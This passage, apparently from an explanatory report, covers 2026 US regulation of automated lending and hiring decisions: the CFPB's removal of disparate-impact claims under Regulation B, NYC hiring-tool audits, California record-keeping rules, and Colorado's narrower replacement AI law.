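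Lenders also have less legal reason to compare groups than they did before July 2026. Until then, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact, meaning that a practice could be illegal because of its effect on a group even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the agency has removed this test and now holds that the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Intentional discrimination is still illegal.

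The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs have challenged the change in court. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026).

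The same rule limits how lenders can gather data on groups they have neglected. Special purpose credit programs, which let a lender design loans for a disadvantaged group, can no longer select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. A trial for people with short credit files doesn't select people by any of these characteristics.

### Records and audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The audit doesn't examine job performance, so it can't show whether the tool wrongly rejects good candidates. Because audits are annual, a vendor might also retrain the model several times between them. The city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, which could hide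 disparities at any one of them.

California has no equivalent audit requirement. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for that employer. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

Colorado's new law covers both lending and employment. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to keep compliance records, such as model versions and change logs, for at least three years after a decision. Vendors must tell their customers about updates likely to materially affect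 a system's results, including changes to model parameters. A lender that retrains a model only for its own use doesn't have to send these notices but must still keep records.

When a Colorado lender or employer rejects someone with the help of an automated system, that person can ask for a human to reconsider, where this is commercially reasonable. These appeals may correct some mistakes, but they also mean some accepted applicants will be people who chose to appeal and persuaded a reviewer. Unless the company records those cases as overrides, its next model will be trained as if they were typical of everyone with the same features.

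Colorado's new AI law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. The earlier act would have required impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). From January, Colorado companies will have to keep a history of their models, but the new law doesn't require them to check whether each retrained version has started to exclude a group.
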